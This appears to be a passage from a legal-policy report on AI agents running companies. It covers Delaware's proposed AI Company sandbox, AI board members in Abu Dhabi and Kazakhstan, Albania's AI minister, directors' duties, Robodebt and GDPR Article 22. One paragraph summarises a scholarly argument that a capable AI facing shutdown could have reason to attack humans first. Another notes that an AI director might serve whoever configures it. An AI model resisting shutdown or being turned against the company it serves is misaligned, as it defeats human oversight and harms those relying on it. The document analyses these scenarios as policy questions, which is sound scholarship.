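A committee with ten voting members would decide who may form an AIC. It would include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, and lawyers and AI practitioners appointed by the governor. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, and either administer the programme or name someone else to do it. The administrator would have ten business days to review an application, consult the relevant agencies and make a recommendation. The committee would normally have to decide within 30 days of the filing, with limited extensions.

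Applicants describe the test, its risks to the public and their plan for ending it. They swear that they can switch the agent off. They also list the state laws and licensing rules they want to be exempt from, though criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. The committee cannot waive a rule if the agency that enforces it objects. When Spotlight Delaware asked which rules applicants might want to avoid, the AI Commission's Patrick Callahan said the state would find out when they applied.

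Before dealing with a customer or supplier, the AIC must disclose its owner, that a liability shield applies, that the state does not endorse it and when the test will end. Anyone who does business with it after that accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, as the only court for disputes about the transaction. The owner of the spoiled food would have received this notice and could have asked the AIC's owner for a guarantee, but a neighbour whose building the agent damaged would have had no such chance. The draft also does not require the AIC to give the notice to its own employees.

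An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. Under a literal reading, a shop like Luna's could sell candles to a hotel but not to someone who walked in from the street. The draft's references to consumer complaints suggest that the drafters may not have meant to exclude individuals.

The administrator could immediately suspend a test if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it was breaking the law, exceeding its approved scope or harming the state's residents. The administrator could also order the AIC to dissolve. A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acted unlawfully, strayed from its purpose or had been without an agent for 30 days.

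Each test could last up to 24 months, the sandbox would run for 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Firms would have to keep their records for two years after leaving the programme, but some claimants would have three years from the public notice of dissolution to sue. A firm could therefore lawfully delete the agent's log while a victim still had time to bring a case in which the log was the main evidence.

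### Whether the new company is needed

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. They argue that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail and that, without a legal way to operate in the United States, such businesses would move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They say the AIC would give the public a known defendant with money behind it and an agent that officials can stop.

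Werbach's *Agents, Inc* supports part of this diagnosis. It argues that the law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm, establish who authorised the agent and ensure that funds are available. Existing law cannot provide these on its own when agents act. An AIC would help with each of these because it has a named owner, a log and a capital requirement.

However, this would help only where firms volunteered, because the draft doesn't require anyone who runs an AI agent to form an AIC. A business that would go offshore to stay anonymous has little reason to choose a company that must publish its owner's name and record every action. The likely applicants are firms that courts could already find. Their victims could be worse off, since they might be able to claim only against the AIC instead of the whole firm.

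This is why critics quoted by Fasken call the AIC a "solution in search of a problem". Andon Labs opened its shop without a new type of company, and Air Canada could not avoid paying for its chatbot's promise. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would create a company to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. He also reports that Ann Lipton questions whether the shield would work at all.

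Criticism of the AIC's liability shield should take into account what an ordinary LLC already allows. A firm can form an LLC, let an AI agent make its decisions and keep a human manager on paper. The owner gets limited liability without having to meet a set minimum of capital, accept an open-ended duty to add more or log every action. An AIC would impose all three requirements. In return, the owner would get a clear legal status for the agent, possible exemptions from regulation and firmer protection against creditors who pursue the owner's own assets. A firm that needs no exemption may find this a poor trade, so the programme could end up with few participants.

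Norm Ai's role has also drawn criticism. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for the AIC came from the official who would run the programme and the founder of a company that helped design it. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership to develop the framework for industry's involvement. Spotlight Delaware names Zeberkiewicz, of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, as the bill's principal drafter, so the charge that a vendor wrote the law goes too far. But Norm Ai could still profit from the law. Its software checks an agent's actions against preset limits and produces the kind of log an AIC would need, according to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. Fasken describes such built-in limits as a central requirement of the sandbox, but the June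 draft contains no such rule. If legislators add one, they should make sure that more than one supplier can meet it.

The state also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". The sandbox itself would earn little, since at $1,000 per AIC the state would need 20,000 of them to raise that income by one percent. The officials who judge the trial would know that substantial revenue would come only later, if the legislature made the AIC permanent.

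Outsiders would find it hard to check that judgement. Firms that the committee rejects and residents who object to an approval could not appeal to a court, and the committee's rules would also be exempt from the usual judicial review. People harmed by an AIC could still sue the AIC itself. Records that firms submit would be exempt from public disclosure, which fits badly with Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's promise to test AI commerce "in daylight". The committee would have to publish a final report within six months after the last test ended, but legislators might have to decide whether to extend the act before the report came out.

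In October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

### Companies with no human members

A company with no human owner or manager may already be possible. In the mid-2010s Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how someone could create one from an ordinary LLC. The founder forms an LLC with herself as the only member and transfers software to it. She signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, under which the company will do whatever the software decides. Then she resigns. If the LLC survives her departure, it has no owner but can still own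 property and make contracts on the software's instructions.

The last step is doubtful because state laws generally dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override that rule, because the statute did not list it among the rules that members may not change. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators had never intended this and that courts would not read the statutes so literally. Nay drew on Bayern's reasoning in a 2023 essay in *Science*, which argued that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge.

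The Delaware draft blocks this route for AICs. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that. An owner's membership ends automatically on death, bankruptcy or dissolution, and no AIC may own another. But a Delaware LLC may own an AIC, so if Bayern is right about any Delaware LLC, an LLC with no human members could own an AIC, which has no human manager. The sandbox committee would probably notice, since applicants must name a human contact and disclose the legal history of their key personnel. A permanent law without a committee would need an explicit rule that an AIC's ownership must trace back to a living person.

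The draft would leave ordinary LLC law as it is, so anyone who found the AIC too demanding could still use a memberless LLC, to whatever extent that works. Legislators who worry about ownerless companies could reasonably require every LLC without members to dissolve.

### States that deny AI legal personality

Several states appear to have moved in the opposite direction from Delaware. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it in 2024.

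These laws would not clearly stop an AIC from doing business. The AIC would have legal personality, as any company does, and the AI agent would only manage it. The warehouse contract, the money and the debts would belong to the company. The draft counts the agent as a "person" wherever its rules apply that word to the manager, but this lets the agent do a manager's job without giving it any property. Ohio's House Bill 469, from 2025, contrasts more directly with the draft because it would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers and from owning property.

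Victims are affected more by whether courts outside Delaware would honour the owner's limited liability. American courts usually apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs and to whether its owners must pay its debts. The Innovation Attorney asks whether they would do the same for a company with no human making its decisions. A judge in Utah might hesitate to leave a local victim with a quarter of her losses for the sake of another state's experiment. The disclosure rules send disputes over an AIC's transactions to Delaware, but someone who never dealt with the AIC has not agreed to this and could sue at home.

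### Letting AI systems own property

Some scholars would go further and give rights to the AI itself. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) argues that the law could recognise a self-aware AI as a legal person that could serve as a company's director or manager and even be one of its members. An AI member would own a share of the business, which the Delaware draft does not allow.

One argument for such ownership is that it might deter misconduct. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson compares AI agents with banks, which regulators make more cautious by requiring them to put their own capital at risk. AI agents today own nothing that a court could take, so Pearson considers whether agents with assets would behave better, either because they feared losing those assets or because they wanted to gain more.

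An AIC would not provide this test. After the accident at the warehouse, the owner and the creditors would bear the loss, and the agent would have nothing to lose. The agent might no longer exist when the court ruled, because the draft lets the owner change its abilities and training at will, as long as the summary in the operating agreement stays accurate. The owner would have to apply any lesson by retraining or replacing the agent.

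Arbel and colleagues would address this with the A-corp, their proposed company run by AI systems for human owners. They distinguish two problems of identity. The "thin" problem is connecting an AI's act to a responsible human, which an AIC's public certificate and signed records would also do. The "thick" problem is finding a lasting entity with coherent goals that can respond to punishment. They expect A-corps to solve the thick problem over time, because AI managers trying to keep the company's resources would share control only with systems that have the same goals. The Delaware draft contains nothing to bring this about, and an owner who regularly replaced the agent would make it less likely.

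*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the scholars behind the A-corp, gives a different reason for letting AIs own property. It considers a case in which humans and a highly capable AI have conflicting goals. Humans may want to switch the AI off, so the AI has a reason to attack first, which gives humans a reason to act sooner. If the AI could own property, make contracts and sue when people broke them, both sides could profit from trading for years and would lose those profits by fighting. The argument depends on the AI caring about future gains and on humans remaining useful trading partners. If an AI could do everything more cheaply by itself, or could seize what it wanted, trade would give it less reason to avoid a fight.

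Giving AIs property rights would also change who receives the wealth. An AI has no living costs apart from computing and never retires, so it could reinvest nearly everything it earned. At a return of 10 percent a year, a million dollars would grow to about 117 million in 50 years, and no human would have a claim on it unless the law created one through taxes or ownership. Under the Delaware draft, the same profits would go to the AIC's owner.

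## AI systems given seats on boards and in a government

Organisations outside Delaware have already given AI systems official posts, while Delaware's legislators have not yet voted on letting an AI agent manage a company. International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, has an AI observer on its board of directors, the group that supervises a company's managers and approves its largest decisions. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has an AI director with a vote. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or directly to citizens. Albania has an AI minister.

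### An observer in Abu Dhabi

In February 2024, IHC, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, announced the appointment of an AI system, Aiden Insight, to a new position on its board. Fortune (2024) put the company's value at 238 billion dollars at the time. IHC (2024) credited the system to the Emirati AI company G42, working with Microsoft. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes the position as non-voting. Ospanov (2025) reports in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Aiden follows the discussion live, picks out its main themes and offers analysis and recommendations.

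An observer without a vote raises few legal problems, because the human directors still make every decision and answer for it. It is harder to tell how much they rely on Aiden. IHC told a newspaper that the system draws on the company's internal data (Reddy, 2024, *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*). In a later release on Zawya, IHC claims that Aiden has "significantly enhanced" the board's decision-making. Both accounts come from IHC, which has good reason to praise its own system. In the release, IHC also credits a different Emirati company, aleria, with developing Aiden entirely in the country. Directors who rely on the analysis should know which company can change the software.

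At most, Aiden has influence, like a consultant who sits in on meetings. Kole (2024) notes in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* that Deep Knowledge Ventures in Hong Kong had already put an AI called Vital on its board a decade earlier.

### A vote in Kazakhstan

On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the state's stakes in oil, mining, railways, energy and telecommunications. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as an independent digital director with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, analyses the board's decisions since 2008, and runs on a supercomputer that belongs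 to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

At its first meeting, in October, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 percent in a year. This matches the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), which reports a rise from 411 to 721 billion tenge. But it also lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period, and 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the later one. The figure of 414 looks wrong, since it implies fewer contracts than producers. The mistake may be in the government's summary and not in SKAI's report, but a careful director would have asked about it.

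*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. In 2025 the board met in person five times and held its other 16 meetings by absentee vote, so at least one of SKAI's six must have been an absentee vote. Somebody presumably had to fill in or sign SKAI's ballot. Ospanov, a lawyer in Kazakhstan, had asked who would do this, because Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions.

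The appointment is also legally doubtful. Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a "natural person" (a human being) to be a director. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov points out that this rule determines who elects the directors but not who may be one. That seems right, since on the fund's reading the government could also elect another company. Birchall reports that the financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI has still kept its seat. A draft listing document from the state railway, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX), describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

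An investor who thinks that SKAI's vote made a board decision invalid has little recourse. Ospanov explains that two groups can challenge a decision in court: directors who voted against it or missed the meeting, and shareholders, if it harms their rights or the company. The only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. A bank that lends to the fund belongs to neither group, even though the board approves large borrowings. Ospanov therefore advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a decision is invalidated.

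The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote could matter when the human members are divided. For most of the last three months of 2025, SKAI sat with six humans. If they had split three to three, SKAI's vote would have decided the matter, unless the chairman had a casting vote. With a seventh human on the board, SKAI could turn a four-to-three majority into a tie.

In practice, though, this power belongs to the people who set up and instruct the system. The fund develops SKAI, and the government can remove it. The government already chose every director, so it had little need for another vote. Fergana News asked at the time whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt. The fund's later reports give that suspicion some support, because they describe AI as a way to process information and prepare recommendations. The fund had told the Kazakh stock exchange that SKAI was an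 independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists only four independent directors, all human.

SKAI is also the name of a wider set of assistants that Samruk-Kazyna is developing for procurement, finance, investment and other work. It plans to combine them into one. If managers write a proposal with the same software that later votes on it, the vote is a weak check. Anthropic's shop had this problem when one AI agent supervised another that ran on the same model.

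In November 2026 the fund's human managers came under investigation. Forbes.kz's *Премьер-министр РК Бектенов сделал заявление о фонде «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Bektenov confirmed law enforcement was investigating certain officials, and called it a specific case that cast no doubt on the whole group. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was much harsher on 1 December, calling the fund a symbol of large-scale corruption that had also existed under its earlier heads, according to Forbes.kz's *Токаев* (2026). Ак Жайык's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»* reports that he complained that the boards of the fund's companies had become sinecures and that its reforms were cosmetic.

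This doesn't prove that SKAI failed. Tokayev was describing problems much older than SKAI, and software that processes board papers cannot detect what managers leave out of them. But the fund had promised more transparency. Tokayev also cited state auditors who found that the fund had dropped missed targets from its development plan. SKAI should be good at comparing an old plan with a new one, but the comparison helps only if someone asks for it and acts on the result.

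### Albania's minister for tenders

Albania's AI minister, Diella, began as a chatbot. The country's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later made it a minister (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). It was appointed in September 2025, under Prime Minister Edi Rama, to fight corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services.

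Having a program choose suppliers in place of an official has some appeal because a program can't be bribed, but people can still rig a tender before the program receives any bids. Suppose a ministry wants to buy computers, and one firm offers them for 900,000 euros while an official's friend asks for a million. The official adds a requirement for a certificate that only the friend holds. An AI that applies the rules perfectly will exclude the cheaper offer. To prevent this, the AI would need the power to question the requirements, and somebody outside the ministry would have to take its questions seriously.

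Members of parliament objected that the constitution requires a minister to be a citizen and a human being, according to *Albanië, van harte!*, a post on the Dutch blog GeenStijl. The objection matters in practice because parliament can question a human minister and a court can punish one who takes bribes. Neither can do this to Diella, so Rama and his officials have to answer for whatever it does. It is unclear which contracts, if any, Diella has awarded, or whether it can sign anything. Rama did little to make the position look serious when he announced in October 2025 that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 AI children, intended for members of parliament.

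The agency that built Diella is under investigation over a suspected scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), published on the minister's first anniversary. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, also reports suspected cooperation with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, describes Diella as a smokescreen for embezzlement.

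The suspicions about the agency undermine the reason for having an AI minister, although they are unproven and do not show that Diella's own output was corrupt. Replacing officials with software removes the temptation to take bribes only if the people who control the software are honest, and Diella's builders are under investigation for the offence it was supposed to prevent. Rama still defended Diella at the United Nations in September 2026. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he described its purpose as making public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

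So far Diella looks mainly like an announcement. If it does influence tenders, the agency that built it has probably gained more power than Diella's title suggests, and bidders have to deal with an official they cannot question.

### What a director owes the company

Directors have two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Suppose the furniture maker's board is deciding whether to buy its packaging supplier. A director who votes without looking at the supplier's accounts breaches the duty of care. A director who secretly owns part of the supplier and votes for the purchase breaches the duty of loyalty.

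Under the business judgement rule, courts generally leave a board's decision alone, even if it turns out badly, as long as the directors were reasonably informed, had no undisclosed conflict of interest and believed they were acting for the company. Without this protection, few sensible directors would approve a risky investment.

*AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports how Elani Vogel, a forensics manager, applies these rules to AI under South African law. Directors may rely on information from others but must weigh it, a principle that goes back to a 1980 judgment. A director who simply adopts an AI's answer may lose the protection of the business judgement rule and have to pay for the company's loss. Vogel suggests having a human expert check the AI's output first, though the director must still reach the decision independently. Automation bias could weaken both the expert's check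 and the director's own judgement.

These duties help to explain why most company law requires directors to be human. A court can question a human director about what she knew, make her pay damages or ban her from running companies. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers board meetings, told Birchall that the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible and that nobody can vouch that it is fit for the job. Ospanov notes one exception to the rule, the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan with its own commercial law, where a company can serve as a director. But a company, unlike an AI system, can own assets and pay damages.

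Conflict-of-interest rules are especially hard to apply to an AI director. Samruk-Kazyna's directors must declare any conflict and then abstain. SKAI has no shares or relatives, but it depends on Kazakhtelecom's computers. If the board voted on a contract with Kazakhtelecom, a human director whose job depended on that company would have to declare the conflict. Someone else would have to declare it for SKAI, probably a manager with interests of their own.

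### Zhaoyi Li's artificial fiduciaries

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another's interest, as a director does for the company. In a 2024 law review article, Zhaoyi Li proposed changing company law so that AI systems could be fiduciaries too. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway 2026) reviews the proposal. Li would give AI systems a minority of board seats, as independent directors, and treat them as something "between a human fiduciary and a tool". The law would guarantee a number of human directors and set the AI's term limits, contract renewals and voting rights. Shareholders would be able to sue the AI.

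Li's case starts from the faults of human boards. Independent directors are supposed to supervise the managers, but they may be friends with the chief executive, know too little or not try hard enough. An AI could read everything and would have no friendships to protect. Li would judge its care by the quality of its training data and whether its output met the standard expected of a director. To ensure its loyalty, she would require impartial programmers, varied data and procedures to catch biased or deceptive output.

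One objection is that nobody can punish a machine. Suppose a board has four humans and one AI. The humans split evenly over buying a rival for 100 million dollars, the AI votes in favour, and the rival turns out to be worth 60 million. The shareholders can sue the AI for the missing 40 million, but it owns nothing. Most human directors could not pay such a sum either, and companies commonly insure them. But a human director fears for her savings, her reputation and her next appointment. The AI's supplier might worry about losing contracts, which is a reason to let shareholders sue the supplier. Li builds on an earlier proposal by Steve Bainbridge and Todd Henderson about firms that provide board services, and such a firm would at least have money and a reputation to lose.

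Critics can also argue that an AI's lack of personal interests does not make it loyal to the company. Having nothing to gain from a deal removes one reason to betray the company, but the AI may still serve whoever configures it. Before the vote on the rival, the chief executive could have its instructions changed to favour growth over low debt. A human director under similar pressure could complain to the other directors or resign in public, while the AI might just argue persuasively for a yes vote.

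Li's demand for impartial programmers does not solve this if the managers choose the programmers. Shareholders could instead pick the supplier, forbid changes to the system shortly before a vote, and have an auditor record every change. That would make an AI director much more independent than SKAI, whose owner and managers control both its seat and its software. But a company with a single controlling shareholder would gain little, because that shareholder would still choose the supplier.

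Li also considers the risks that human directors will defer too much to the AI and that its objectivity is an illusion. Heminway, who advises boards and sits on some, remains unconvinced and would not suggest an AI colleague to them. She also asks how different Li's proposal is from what directors already do with ordinary AI tools.

### Boards that use AI without giving it a seat

McEnteggart told Birchall that directors mostly use AI to summarise long board papers and tidy up minutes. One chief executive, however, has an AI play an investor who attacks the company's strategy, and a director at a firm that often buys other companies asks AI to argue against every deal. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings.

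Many companies still lack rules for using AI in board work. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey from July 2026 in which nearly half of public companies had yet to formally enable or standardise this use, and most had no AI policy specifically for the board. In a separate survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49 percent of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and employs Jørgensen. "Reviewing" could also mean anything from a written rule to a brief discussion.

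Jørgensen expects AI to raise the standard for directors, who may struggle to defend missing a risk that a common tool would have found. If courts agree, they could find a director careless for ignoring AI or for following it blindly. A written policy would help her show that she did neither, especially if the board kept a record of what the AI produced and why the directors accepted or rejected it.

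Boards still very rarely give AI a formal vote. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of some that have. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, calls such a vote "a dangerous leap", even though her company would like AI to speak in meetings. But an AI can settle a decision without having a vote. McEnteggart said that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job, and the minutes in such cases may record only how the humans voted.

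## Australia's Robodebt and Europe's right to a human decision

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits. Unlike SKAI or Diella, it used no AI in the modern sense. Its software compared welfare records with tax records and did simple arithmetic. It matters for AI because the government adopted the software's output as its own decisions, and because clerks, lawyers, tribunal members and ministers could all have objected. European law relies heavily on people in such positions to catch a machine's mistakes.

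### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave yearly totals. The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, used to find around 300,000 mismatches a year between its own records and the tax office's, but had enough staff to investigate only about 20,000. Robodebt removed most of the work of investigating. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the department spread the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as real earnings.

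Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
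| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$100 |

Mia received exactly what she was owed. Averaging makes it look as if she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, which creates a debt of A$5,850. The department also added a 10 percent penalty to some debts, and this would bring hers to A$6,435.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. Before Robodebt, staff used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about the method in 2017. He recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

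To disprove the debt, Mia would have needed payslips that might have been many years old. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent never responded to the department, far more than it had assumed.

Estimates of the number of victims differ because they cover different groups. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* includes debts that people had not yet paid, and gives a total of at least A$1.76 billion in wrongful claims against some 433,000 people. The first class action had about 648,000 members. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported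 in July 2023, heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the department pursued them. It was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### What officials and ministers knew

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch in 2014, when the government was looking for savings. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the inquiry's report, says that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, obtained legal advice that averaged debts might not be lawful. It also reports that when Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, just over 95 percent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but after this test nobody in charge had good reason to think averaging was accurate.

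In January 2015 a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by deleting the references to averaging and new legislation from part of a draft briefing, without changing the plan. The briefing that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed in February still stated that the plan needed a change in the law. By the time the proposal reached a Cabinet committee in March, it stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

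The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent. In the Commission's view, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal obstacle had disappeared.

Outside checks also failed to stop the scheme in 2017. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it that year, Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice and later supplied it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited his report to defend it. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but kept averaging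 other people's incomes.

One member of that tribunal, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled against the government over Robodebt five times. He testified that he lost his post afterwards (The New Daily, 2024). In 2018 Social Services paid a law firm for advice on averaging but left the advice in draft. Recipients challenged averaging in the Federal Court in 2019. In September that year the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on averaging that left the government without an arguable defence. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income.

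### Why adding a person did not fix it

Staff ran Robodebt's first checks by hand from July 2015, a year before the online system opened, and this manual version already greatly increased the use of income averaging. After a public outcry in early 2017, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before the department could calculate a debt from averaged income.

More contact with staff may have helped some people. About 20 percent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended without a debt, compared with about 48 percent under the version that began in February 2017. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the department still used averaging in 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations over the following three financial years. An officer who checked Mia's case could confirm that 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000, but had no power to change the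 averaging rule, which was the source of the mistake.

Some staff saw this problem. Compliance officer Colleen Taylor told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She emailed Campbell directly in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

The commission concluded that individual appeals "could make no impression" on a failure this large. As the tribunal case shows, a recipient could have her own debt cancelled while the department sent the same calculation to thousands of people who did not appeal.

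### Compensation and sanctions

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion over eight financial years. The Royal Commission estimated that the government saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it back, for a net loss of A$565 million before the second class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

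The first settlement, approved in 2021, combined A$112 million in compensation with refunds and cancelled debts. Almost a third of the class members received no payment (Williams, McEwan and Carter, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, 2021), and the rest got about A$250 each on average. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, some claimants challenged the settlement as unfair (Services Australia, *Notice of proposed settlement*, 2025).

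On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million goes to about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to pay before the end of 2026. The new claims included misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care. In the opening summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) refers to a "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence". Because the parties settled, no trial decided whether particular officials had committed misfeasance.

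Sanctions against individuals have been much lighter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times, but both had already left the service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people and in March 2026 found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell, for misleading Social Services officials, and Serena Wilson of Social Services, for misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the others, including Morrison. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the agency sent neither case to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The government has since published the Royal Commission's secret chapter, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports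 that all the investigations the Royal Commission recommended are complete.

Taxpayers have therefore paid for nearly all of the harm. The Royal Commission also asked for a consistent law on automated decisions and a body able to audit them. Similar problems have continued in another welfare programme, which can suspend or cancel benefits when people miss compulsory job-seeking activities. According to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026), cancellations resumed in October 2026 after a pause of more than two years, during which the Ombudsman exposed unlawful cancellations.

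### Article 22 and the two credit-score rulings

The European Union already had a remedy for automated decisions in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a demand to repay benefits would normally qualify.

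An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In the third, the law that authorises the decision must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. A welfare claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend on her country's legislation.

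The word "solely" creates a larger gap. If a bank clerk glances at a credit score and then refuses a loan, the bank can argue that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

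The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Without that ruling, nobody could have given the woman a proper answer, because SCHUFA would have said it had decided nothing and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty to answer on the organisation that understands the calculation. Lenders and agencies can still dispute what "draws strongly" means, for example when staff reject a tenth of the applicants with good scores.

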